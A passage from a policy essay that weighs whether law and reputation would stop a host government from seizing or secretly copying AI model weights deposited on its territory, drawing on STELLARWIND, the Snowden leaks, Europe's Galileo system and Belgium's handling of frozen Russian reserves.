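Sceptics reply that the depositors fix most of C in calm years, when they write the treaty, while V has no upper limit in an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government started STELLARWIND, a surveillance programme that exploited the country's position at the centre of the world's data networks. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, saw no reason to hold back from using that position, saying, "This is a home game for us." Farrell and Newman recount that the government's own Office of Legal Counsel eventually found STELLARWIND illegal. Other programmes that exploited the same position soon replaced it.

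The United States lost little when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed its surveillance in 2013. It partly limited government access to Americans' data, tried to reassure its allies and gave up its oversight of ICANN, which manages the internet's system of names and addresses. But its European allies still depended heavily on American intelligence and had no better alternative.

The history of GPS also supports the sceptics. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington because, in Woodward and Rogoyski's view, such assurances are never fully credible. European governments spent billions to avoid relying on an ally's promise, so they evidently didn't think law and reputation were enough.

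The American record on the internet fits both views. The US government refrained from cutting countries off, which everyone would have noticed, but secretly collected data on a huge scale. There is therefore much better reason to trust law and reputation to prevent open seizure than to prevent secret copying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but this does little to change that conclusion, since a successful theft might never become public.

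The disagreement about open seizure is mainly over what happens to C in a crisis. If the model becomes five times as valuable to the host, the depositors probably care more about it too and may punish its loss more severely. If C also rose fivefold, the host would gain 60 and lose 200, so it would leave the encrypted weights alone. But a government that fears losing a war or an election within a year has little reason to worry about deposits it might lose in ten years, so C could just as well fall as V rises.

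With Russia's reserves, the potential cost to Belgium grew with the amount used, because Belgium feared having to repay whatever the EU spent. With model weights, the host's cost does not automatically rise with the model's value. Depositors could link the two by setting the host's bond as a share of the model's estimated value and revising it every year, although annual revisions would be too slow for a sudden crisis.
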